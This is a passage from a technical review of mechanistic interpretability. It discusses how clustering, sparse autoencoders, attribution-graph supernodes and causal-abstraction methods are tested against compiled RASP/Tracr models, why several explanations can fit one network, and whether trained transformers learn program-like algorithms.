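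In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) comes closest to testing whether grouping methods recover the true variables. He compiled two RASP programs that check whether the previous token is `a` and the current one is `b`. For each of four intermediate steps, he removed the pair of residual-stream directions that the compiler uses and recorded how the output changed. He then measured how well other pairs could account for that change, fitting each pair on three quarters of the input sequences and testing it on the rest.

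The compiler's pairs had an error of practically zero, while pairs belonging to other named variables had errors of at least 0.67. However, the best of 500 random pairs had errors between 0.009 and 0.058, depending on the step. The compiler's pairs are still distinguishable from these, but only because a compiled model permits an exact answer. In a trained network, even the right directions would leave some error, so a researcher could easily mistake a random pair with an error of 0.009 for the real one.

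The test failed in two situations. At the programs' final outputs, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair. When Lžičař let the two directions in a pair mix freely, instead of scaling each separately, the test could no longer pick out the compiler's pair in three of the four intermediate steps. This matters for DAS because it learns a subspace and doesn't distinguish the directions inside it. Lžičař also supplied all the candidates and used the compiler's directions to define the target, so the test measures whether one can recognise the right variable, which is easier than finding it.

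### Clusters of activations

Clustering needs no high-level model. It groups nearby activations in the network and treats each group as one value of a variable. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a visible symbol at each step.

X's main process has four states and six symbols. From state 1, for example, it has a 70% chance of staying put, a 20% chance of moving to state 2 and a 10% chance of moving to state 3. The process comes in three versions, which differ only in how much the symbols reveal about the state. State 1 emits its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium one and 24% in the hard one.

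X trained five two-layer transformers on each version until they predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. It then sorted their activations into four clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and used the true states to match the clusters to states. On new sequences, X counted how often the network moved from each cluster to each other cluster and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities. The table gives the average divergence between the two, which is 0 for a perfect match.

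| Version | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled labels | Trained network, sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.117 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.258 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.416 |

In the easy version, clustering recovers the states almost as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. The difference of about 0.006 could easily be chance (p = 0.32). X added this comparison in a revision. The trained network clearly beats the original controls, which were shuffled and random labels. The untrained network probably does so well because the residual stream starts as an encoding of the latest symbol, which usually identifies the state in the easy version. Clustering by symbol therefore recovers the states even if the network has learned nothing.

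Shuffled labels test whether the clusters carry any information about the states. An untrained network tests whether that information came from training, which any claim about a learned algorithm depends on. The same control would suit any grouping method, including DAS, given the results in wide random networks. It is still needed when the ground truth is known, because in the easy version the clusters match the true states fairly well.

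The medium version gives better evidence. Training lowered the error in all five networks, by 0.049 on average (p = 0.009). In the hard version, the clusters did no better than random labels. A second process with different transition probabilities showed the same decline from easy to hard.

X also intervened on the trained networks. Swapping in an activation from a different cluster changed the output more than swapping in one from the same cluster. The gap was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and only 0.002 in the hard one. In another test, X replaced an activation with the average activation of a chosen cluster and measured how far the output was from what the corresponding state would emit:

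| Version | No replacement | Right cluster | Wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

In the hard version, the cluster supposed to represent the wrong state helps as much as the one supposed to represent the right state.

The networks in the hard version may not have four separate regions to find, so the K-means result doesn't show that the method missed four variables' worth of structure. The ground truth here belongs to the process that produced the data, and the network is never given its states. Even an ideal observer could name the current state only 56% of the time in the easy version and 38% in the hard one. To predict well, a network should track a probability for every state, and these probabilities can vary smoothly.

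The experiment is also small, and X examined one place in each network. X gave k-means the correct number of states and used the true labels to name the clusters. Without labels, a researcher would have four unnamed clusters and 24 ways to match them to the states. This help makes the absolute scores optimistic, but the comparison with untrained networks is fair because they had the same help.

### Sparse autoencoder features

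A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activations using a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is a direction that can involve many neurons, so the autoencoder is already a kind of grouping. Ideally, each feature would correspond to one value of a true variable.

Grouping methods are hard to check for the same reason that circuits are. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice between toy models with predefined features and realistic tasks whose circuits have already been studied in detail. Its method computes reference features for tasks in language models such as GPT-2 small, which makes the test more realistic, but no one built those features into the model.

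*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) does use compiled models, and reports a perfect score on four Tracr programs, including `frac_prevs` and the sorting program. But the score only measures how well the method identifies which query, key and value vectors belong to the circuit. The ground truth includes a vector if it writes something non-trivial to the residual stream. This test is easy because the other vectors in a compiled model contribute practically nothing. It also doesn't show whether any feature matches a variable like `target_pos`.

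Of the experiments here, only X's compares an autoencoder's features with known states. Clustering the features instead of the raw activations made little difference in the easy version and made the results worse in the other two (last column of the first table). This is weak evidence against autoencoders in general, because X tested only one small autoencoder, with 128 features, and trained it for only two passes through the data.

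No study appears to have tested whether sparse autoencoder features recover the variables of a compiled or SIIT model, although Anders and Garriga-Alonso had planned to. Sparse autoencoders are meant mainly to solve superposition, so a test on models without it would provide little evidence about how useful they are.

### Supernodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features or neurons contributed to one particular output, and how they affected each other. Researchers make the graph readable by merging features with similar roles into supernodes, which is the most literal form of coarse-graining in current use.

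ADAG, the automatic method by Arora and colleagues, groups neurons by what they respond to and what they cause. For each neuron and prompt, it estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron raised or lowered each likely output. It then calculates how similar two neurons are on each count, sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

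similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the similarity of two neurons' inputs, b is the similarity of their outputs, and the overall similarity is the harmonic mean of a and b. Suppose both neurons respond to "Dallas", with a = 0.9. If one raises the score for Austin and the other lowers it, b is negative and is set to zero, so the overall similarity is zero. If b is 0.3, the overall similarity is 0.45. The harmonic mean is low unless both values are high, which keeps neurons with opposite effects apart. ADAG averages these similarities over prompts and uses spectral clustering to divide the neurons into groups, with the number of groups chosen by the researcher.

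Arora and colleagues judged the groups partly by how well separated they were. On a standard measure, where 1 is best and 0 means that groups overlap, their method scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. Simpler clustering methods mostly scored lower. The low scores suggest that the neurons don't fall into sharply distinct groups, so the grouping depends heavily on how many groups the researcher picks.

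Another test of ADAG used prompts asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city, a task already analysed by hand. For Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B normally gives Austin a probability of 96.5%. Setting one group, labelled "Dallas Texas", to zero reduced this to 52.7% and raised the probability of Oklahoma to 22.1%. This agrees with the earlier analysis, in which the model first recalls the state and then its capital. It shows that the group has roughly the effect its label suggests, but not that it contains exactly the right neurons, since a group with a few neurons missing or added might behave much the same.

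Patel and colleagues use a simpler approach. They give a language model, GPT-5 mini, a description of each feature and have it propose groups for the 50 most influential ones, sort the rest into those groups, and merge or drop groups that seem redundant or irrelevant. On 100 questions about capitals, this produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the method missed them, and in the third the graph didn't contain them. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely.

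The high success rate could also arise because GPT-5 mini produces the groups that the task would suggest, whether or not the studied model uses them. Its prompt includes the question, the studied model's three most likely answers, and instructions to keep intermediate reasoning steps, and its training already covers the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Testing on a familiar task can't rule this out. In arithmetic, where the known internal structure is less obvious, Patel and colleagues found that the labels were too coarse to capture it. Their method also ignores which layer a feature is in and how features affect one another.

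The comparison with human groupings has a similar weakness, because one test favoured GPT-5 mini, which had formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions the test used. Another language model was given a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 81% of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups, when these were about the size of the human ones, and 67% of the time for human groups. When the model had to recognise texts that activated the features, it scored 82% for both.

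*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) runs extra prompts to see what each feature responds to, and merges features with the same role and name. To check the groups, it suppresses the features for one entity and boosts those for another. As a control, it does the same to equally influential features chosen without regard to their labels. This is a good control because changing any set of influential features is likely to change the output.

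None of these methods appears to have been tested with planted variables. Such a test would be especially useful for the language-model approach if the algorithm were arbitrary, so that the annotator couldn't guess it from the prompt.

### Discovering the high-level model itself

Finding the variables and their connections is harder without a proposed algorithm. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, give conditions under which this is possible. They assume that the low-level parts influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors, which become the high-level variables.

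Suppose three early neurons, a, b and c, affect three later ones, d, e and f, in this pattern:

| | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | no |
| b | yes | yes | yes |
| c | no | yes | yes |

Two factors explain the whole table. One takes input from a and b and affects d and e, while the other takes input from b and c and affects e and f. We can tell because the row for b combines the rows for a and c. Neurons a and c each feed a single factor, so Saulus and colleagues call them anchors. Neurons d and f are also anchors, since each receives input from only one factor. If every factor has an anchor on both sides, only one set of factors fits the table, apart from their order.

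In this example, b belongs to two groups. The grouping map described earlier doesn't allow this overlap, but it is realistic for networks whose neurons have several roles. The factors' values are still partly conventional, because doubling a factor and halving its effect changes nothing observable.

In practice, the connections are also unknown, so the method learns them together with the factors. It predicts each low-level variable from its parents and penalises solutions that have loops, lack anchors or use too many connections. Saulus and colleagues tested it on artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 known factors. When the computation into or out of the factors was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones.

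Factors mixed together at random still had correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, so this result is weaker than it sounds. In the settings that Saulus and colleagues describe in detail, the method scored between 0.73 and 0.93, so it did recover something, but sometimes not much more than a random mixture would. When both computations were nonlinear, the correlation fell to 0.63. The theory predicts a drop here because it permits any one-to-one relabelling of a factor's values in this case. A measure that allows for nonlinear relationships stayed between 0.70 and 0.79.

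The researchers also trained five small MLP networks to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, and looked for factors representing divisibility by 2, by 3 and by 6. On the nonlinear measure, these concepts scored 0.72, while irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7 scored 0.07. One factor had a correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even.

Divisibility by 3 is more doubtful, with a correlation of only 0.32. Every number divisible by 6 is also divisible by 3, so a factor that carried only the final answer would have a correlation of about 0.63 with divisibility by 3. The lower correlation is therefore not evidence of a separate variable for divisibility by 3. The network may not use such a variable, and we can't tell whether the method missed it because nobody built a known algorithm into the network.

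This is the only method here that has so far recovered both variables and connections from systems with known answers, but those systems were built to satisfy its assumptions. Saulus and colleagues gave it the correct number of factors and did not test it on a transformer. A compiled model would be a natural next test, but one would first have to check whether the model's variables have anchors, since the proof depends on them.

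### Reading the program back from the weights

In an early attempt, *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), Thurnherr and Riesen trained a model to translate a transformer's weights directly back into code. They made the training data by generating about 533,000 random RASP programs and compiling them with Tracr. The decompiler is itself a transformer, modelled on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. It receives each weight matrix as one token and writes the program a piece at a time.

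The abstract reports that the decompiler reproduced over 30% of test programs exactly and that over 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. These figures come from two different tests:

| | Exact match | Same function | Compiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompiler sees the correct program up to each point | 30% | 41% | 60% |
| Decompiler sees only its own output so far | 26% | 73% | 91% |

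The second row matters more because nobody would have the correct program in a real application. Its first two figures don't measure how often the decompiler recovered the right variables. An exact match is too strict because it counts harmless differences as mistakes. In one case, the decompiler's function replaced negative numbers with zero where the original took the absolute value, which made no difference because the input was never negative.

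Functional equivalence is too lenient because two programs can give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the dataset, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were duplicates. The true rate of recovering the variables is probably between 26% and 73%.

Even so, the decompiler did better than one might expect of a method that never runs the network. Its task was much easier because Tracr keeps the variables separate, so the decompiler has to identify them but not group them. It was also trained on half a million examples from the same random generator, and it has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles.

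In a learned model, gradient descent can spread a variable over many weights and use the same weights for several variables, and no compiler can supply matching pairs of programs and naturally trained weights to learn from. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest compressed Tracr models as an intermediate step. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from ordinarily trained transformers by rewriting the network and then intervening on it. This method doesn't need such pairs, but there is no original program to compare the result with.

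## Can more than one grouping be correct?

Scoring a method against a known algorithm means treating any different answer as wrong. The sorting model is a small counterexample, because its counting step has two equally accurate readings. Some researchers argue that the problem is much larger, and that huge numbers of conflicting explanations of the same network pass the standard tests.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

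In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one input is true, and then looked for explanations in two ways.

The first way starts from the circuit. They ran every possible part of the network with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept the labellings in which every gate followed from the gates feeding into it. Each circuit had 535.8 valid labellings on average, or 45,543 in total.

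The second way starts from the algorithm. They wrote down two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, then searched for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate gates with perfect IIA. After discarding alignments that were narrower versions of others, they found 159, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when starting from circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one when starting from algorithms. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

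These counts overstate the disagreement. A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. The same algorithm found in two places counts as a conflict, although the network may store a variable twice. Some of the gate labels are also compatible. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its two inputs are true. The neuron is an OR gate if we treat any activity above 0 as true, and an AND gate if we treat only activity above 1 as true. A variable with three values would cover both readings, but Méloux and colleagues allow only two values.

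XOR also gives a wrong explanation few chances to fail, because it has only four possible inputs (ignoring the noise added in training) and therefore only 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Spare capacity seems to allow more explanations too, because their number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute up to four gates at once.

Still, two algorithms with different intermediate steps both got perfect scores on one network, and this result is harder to dismiss. Nobody built an algorithm into that network, so we can't say which, if either, is right. Such conflicts should be less likely in a Tracr model, since each variable has its own dimensions and the idle layers write nothing.

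### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more sweeping result. An alignment map can first rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates and then assign variables to those coordinates, as DAS does with a rotation. If the rewriting can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to every network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

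- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

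These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

The XOR network illustrates the proof. Suppose someone claims that a variable V holds the first input, and that the network then computes V xor x₂. Each input produces different activations, so the map can identify the input from them. It rewrites the activations as the value of V and a label for the input. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), swapping V gives the combination "V is 1, and the input is (0, 0)".

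No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can assign it to activations that make the rest of the network return "true", as the algorithm predicts. The map therefore computes the answer, and the network only outputs it. The same construction works for any other swap and any other algorithm. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats it layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry information about earlier variables forward.

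Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such a map, which the existence proof doesn't show. They used reversible neural networks as maps and tested them on the IOI task in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The maps reached 100% IIA even in models with random weights, which can't do the task, and did so at every model size. On a task that involves comparing two pairs of objects, IIA was above 80% in a small untrained MLP.

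However, IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. The map had apparently memorised how to handle particular names instead of finding a general variable for their order. Flexible maps sometimes failed on familiar data too. For the MLP network, IIA stayed near 50% for an algorithm whose variable was a copy of the first object. So although the theorem shows that a perfect score proves nothing if the map is unrestricted, a researcher won't necessarily get one for every false algorithm.

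### What restrictions on the map achieve

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most flexible map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training, whereas the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own progress and approached 100% only at the end. But the restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly, which Tracr models do by construction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations.

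Even linear maps can produce false variables. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when one direction in the activations distinguishes between inputs and an unrelated direction affects the output. A linear map can combine the two and make it look as if the network uses the first to control the second.

Take a model that adds two-digit numbers, and suppose it has two such directions. The value c is 1 if the units add up to more than 9, so that a one must be carried, and 0 otherwise. The model never uses c. The value t is normally 0, but raising it to 1 adds ten to the answer and lowering it to −1 subtracts ten. Consider this map:

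(c, t) → (c, t − c)

For the base 27 + 64, c is 1 and t is 0, so the new coordinates are (1, −1). For the source 18 + 11, they are (0, 0). If we swap the first coordinate, the base becomes (0, −1), which translates back to c = 0 and t = −1. The answer therefore falls from 91 to 81, the same result as removing the carry. The other kinds of swap also work, so the map gets a perfect score for a variable that the model doesn't use.

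Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map like this exists whenever both directions exist and the inputs are separated clearly enough, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear mixing of just two coordinates succeeded. Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The carry subspace may matter slightly, or the model may compensate for its loss, but addition clearly doesn't depend on it much. The same kind of map could also make the "carry" change the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes no sense as arithmetic.

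They also found a map in Pythia-1B through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so a model doesn't need to compute it to produce correct English.

Another restriction requires different variables to occupy separate parts of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that giving each variable its own block of coordinates shows where the network represents it, which agreement under interventions doesn't. This restriction assumes that the variables are separable in those coordinates. It also doesn't rule out a false algorithm, because the proof by Sutter and colleagues already gives every variable a separate coordinate.

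Testing the parts that an explanation leaves out is more effective. The proof's construction uses spare coordinates to store earlier variables, so overwriting them would ruin its predictions. This is a good reason to use a score that includes this kind of test, such as the Causal Abstraction Error that Méloux and colleagues later designed. In the addition example, changing only the second coordinate from −1 to 0 raises the answer to 101, although the explanation gives that coordinate no role. But the researcher would have to overwrite just that coordinate, because the rest of the residual stream contains the digits, which the answer does depend on.

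One could also prefer the simplest map that works. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much more accurate a map must be to justify added complexity, and note that researchers never settled the same question for probes. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simplicity did not narrow the explanations of their networks to one, and ask whether it would be reasonable to reject a different algorithm because it needs one more node. Testing a map on new kinds of input, such as unseen names, seems more practical. It penalises memorisation without requiring a measure of complexity, though someone still has to choose suitable kinds of new input.

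Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If an explanation of a network predicts its behaviour and helps people control it, perhaps it doesn't matter that another explanation would do so equally well. This is reasonable if the explanations agree on the effects of every intervention people care about. The false carry variable fails that condition because it predicts the effects of swaps well but is misleading about the effect of removing it.

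### Less detailed or wrong?

When we check a proposed high-level model against a known program, we have to distinguish a less detailed description from a false one. Sun and Toneva prove in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that a causal abstraction of a causal abstraction is itself a causal abstraction of the original network. So if we can derive the proposed model from the known program by leaving out variables, it is also a causal abstraction of the network. We should therefore accept a description of `frac_prevs` that omits `is_x`. But we should reject a description of the sorting model in which the network repeatedly swaps neighbouring tokens. That procedure also sorts the list, but no component of the model holds a half-sorted list.

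Leaving out all the variables goes too far, because only the inputs and outputs remain and the description is true of every network that does the task. Sun and Toneva prove that if each comparison can choose its own level of detail, any two networks with the same outputs count as having the same algorithm. A benchmark therefore has to fix the level in advance, or report both whether an answer is valid and how many of the key's variables it keeps.

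Merging variables is harder to judge. In the earlier "subtotal" explanation, a network adds the first two numbers and then the third, although it actually adds all three at once. That explanation satisfies the definition of causal abstraction, and so does a rival in which the network starts with the last two. We could reject both by requiring some component to write each variable. But that rule would also reject a useful variable in the small network that returns the larger of two numbers. The description of that network was accurate because it included the gap between the numbers, which no single unit always holds. The answer key therefore has to specify which merged variables are acceptable, and this is easier for a ten-line program than for a long one.

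### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva also developed a test of whether two networks use the same algorithm that doesn't require anyone to describe it. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. To try the test on known cases, they wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, in any order:

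| Program | Method |
|---|---|
| 1 | sort, take the differences between neighbours, check that they are all equal |
| 2 | sort in descending order, add each number's position to it, check that the results are all equal |
| 3 | sort, interleave the list with its reverse, add neighbours, check that the sums are all equal |
| 4 | sort, check that odd and even numbers alternate |
| 5 | check for equal numbers, add neighbouring results, check that the sums are all equal |
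| 6 | replace each number with how many numbers are smaller, check for repeats |

Sun and Toneva describe the first four programs as sorting algorithms and the last two as counting algorithms. They compiled the programs and used SIIT to produce 100 variants of each. The 600 models have two to six layers, two to eight heads per layer, and residual streams of 32 to 2,048 dimensions.

All 600 reached at least 96% accuracy. As with the balanced brackets, this means little if the test lists were random, because only about 0.04% of random lists are valid. The programs as described may also disagree on some lists. For example, the first would accept ten identical numbers, since all the differences would be zero.

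The test compares the models' activations. It measures how well a linear function can turn one model's activations into another's, in both directions, and treats the remaining error as the distance between them. It then takes two variants of algorithm A and one of algorithm B, and checks whether the first variant of A is closer to the second than to B. Let p₁ be the share of trials in which it is, and p₂ the share when A and B trade places. The score, called congruity, is

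congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If A and B are the same algorithm, each share should be about one half, so the score is 1. If A's variants are always closer to each other than to B's, and vice versa, both shares are 1 and the score is 0. A score of 1 doesn't prove that A and B are the same algorithm, because the score is also 1 if p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0. This could happen if A's variants were tightly clustered and B's were scattered around them.

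Variants of the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. An average of 0.01 means that the models were closer to their own kind about 99.5% of the time. The 0.43 may overstate how similar the different sorting algorithms are. If it covers the whole four-by-four block of comparisons, it includes each algorithm's comparison with itself. If those self-comparisons are about 1, the average between different sorting algorithms is only about 0.24.

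Even so, the result makes sense because the sorting algorithms share their first step. It also shows that networks built to do the same task in different ways can differ measurably inside, so the choice between a sorting explanation and a counting one isn't arbitrary. But the test can't show which explanation belongs to which network, and it wouldn't detect two valid groupings of a single algorithm.

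Sun and Toneva measured congruity on the IOI task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with those studies.

This result depends on circuits that other researchers had already found. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by replacing the outputs of heads outside the published circuit with their outputs on a sentence with the names swapped. They assumed that this leaves the algorithm unchanged. If the published circuit leaves out heads that matter, some variants may work differently from the original. The choice of heads also determines in how much detail the test compares the models.

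Each circuit also comes from a different model family, and the two families differ in training data and architecture. Either difference could make activations less similar even if the algorithms were the same. The 600 synthetic models don't have this problem, because their sizes vary widely within each algorithm. Some exceptions are also unexplained, such as the raised congruity between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium. A pair of models from different families with the same known algorithm would be a better test.

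Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2, naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and about the same for articles and prepositions, but significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. Sun and Toneva had expected this because predicting those tokens seems to depend mostly on grammar. But the activations could also be similar because both tasks use grammatical information, even if their algorithms differ, and neither task has a known algorithm to check against.

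## Do ordinarily trained transformers contain programs of this kind?

A compiled model can stand in for a trained one only if gradient descent produces something similar. Much of the evidence comes from research on length generalisation, the ability to handle longer inputs than any seen in training. A transformer should handle longer lists if it carries out an algorithm that works at any length, but not if it has memorised patterns in short ones.

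### Short programs and longer inputs

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on short inputs. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP that forbids most arithmetic on positions. A RASP-L program can check which of two positions comes first or move to the next one, but it can't find the middle of the input, because position encodings learned on short inputs may not support that calculation on long ones.

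Zhou and colleagues wrote short RASP-L programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. Transformers generalised on all four. They failed to generalise on copying strings with repeats, addition, and parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s), which have no simple RASP-L program. Zhou and colleagues then made parity easier by labelling the positions and having the model write down the running answer after each 1. Each step then had a short program, and models trained on strings of up to 40 bits achieved perfect accuracy on 50-bit strings.

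This is good evidence that RASP-L captures something about which tasks are easy. But Zhou and colleagues offered the conjecture to predict behaviour, and did not claim that the learned weights would resemble compiled ones.

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made the conjecture precise with a language called C-RASP. Its programs count the positions so far that meet a condition and compare the counts. To recognise balanced brackets, for example, a program can check that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. They proved that if a C-RASP program solves a task, a transformer that fits the task up to length n/2 will also be correct up to length n, once n is large enough.

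The proof assumes an idealised training procedure that fits every short input perfectly and picks a transformer close to the simplest by a particular measure. Only finitely many algorithms are that simple, so long enough training inputs rule out all the wrong ones. Real training uses a sample of inputs and has no such guarantee, and the theorem gives no figure for how long the inputs must be. Still, the predictions held up on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Huang, Yang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of them and proved that none exists for the other four. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to length 150 on the 13 languages with programs and failed to do so on the other four.

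Bounded parity looks like a counterexample. The task is to accept strings in which the number of a's is even and at most k. A C-RASP program can check whether the count is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to k, yet transformers fail to generalise even when k is 50. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that this program grows with k, and that the number of training examples needed could grow exponentially with the size of the program. Checking only whether there are more than k a's takes a much smaller program, and transformers generalise much better on that task. The explanation is plausible, but the exponential bound is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that bounded parity needs that many examples.

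*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) makes the more basic objection that training may not easily find a short program even if one exists, because a large, randomly initialised transformer probably starts out mixing many computations together. Researchers have to examine a transformer's internals to know what it has learned.

### Building readability into the architecture

Restricting what a transformer can learn can make it readable after training. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduces a modified transformer that can be converted directly into Python code once trained. Its residual stream keeps variables separate, and each attention head reads particular variables and follows a discrete matching rule. Gradient descent can't make discrete choices directly, so training starts with a weighted mixture of the options for each choice and gradually shifts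 the weight until one option remains.

The sharpening can destroy a good solution. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained a model of this type to add numbers. At one point the mixed version got 90.5% of answers entirely right, but the program extracted from the same weights got 14.2%. They also tried the changes proposed in a 2025 successor, Adaptive Transformer Programs. On a task that ranks symbols by frequency, the changes lowered the average share of correct output tokens from 81.8% to 65.0%.

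Even a successfully extracted program can be hard to understand. Two of the frequency-ranking programs that Lee and colleagues examined had more than 2,000 lines each. The researchers could trace why a program gave a particular wrong answer but did not recover the full algorithm.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) restrict the network further in *Weights to Code*. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number, each head learns to copy one value from one position, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. Software then searches for a simple formula that fits each MLP. Different restrictions on the architecture could produce a different program for the same task.

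We can't infer from this what ordinary transformers learn. These networks become programs because their designers restricted them to that form, and the choice of restrictions affects which program they become.

### Rewriting trained weights as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues instead started with small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the normal way. Their method first rewrites the whole network as a program in D-RASP, a version of RASP whose selectors can give any score to a pair of positions.

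The residual stream is a sum, so the method can split it into separate variables by the route the information took. In a network with one layer and one head, the head's input contains only the token and its position, so the attention scores split into four tables, which pair tokens or positions in the query with tokens or positions in the key. These tables are much easier to read than the original weights because their rows and columns stand for actual tokens and positions. The resulting program has 13 lines.

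The rewriting is exact if a linear step, which rescales every vector by the same fixed amount, can stand in for each layer normalisation.

Deeper networks produce very large programs. With four heads per layer, and each MLP split into one function per input, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so there are 2,000 before the fourth layer. Each of that layer's four heads needs a table for every pair of variables, which accounts for 16 million of the 16,201,616 lines in the full program for a four-layer network.

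The next step is to prune the program. This works much like edge subnetwork probing, except that a learned constant replaces whatever a removed connection carried. Training also sets the fixed scaling that replaces layer normalisation. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method prunes connections between whole components before it separates them into routes.

Finally, the method replaces the remaining tables and MLPs with named operations from a library, such as "key equals query" or "pick the largest entry", but only where the program still behaves like the network afterward. In the published programs, this worked for 34% of the selectors and 19% of the MLP operations. People have to interpret most of the others from tables or sample inputs and outputs.

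A program passes if its predictions match the network's at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues then take the shortest program that passes.

### What the extracted programs do

One network learned to copy a string in which no token occurs twice. In simplified notation, its program is:

```
previous = aggregate(select(indices, indices, key == query - 1), tokens)
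next     = aggregate(select(previous, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

Suppose the network has to copy 14, 23, 6, 9 and has just written the 14:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | divider | 14 |
| `previous` | none | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | divider |

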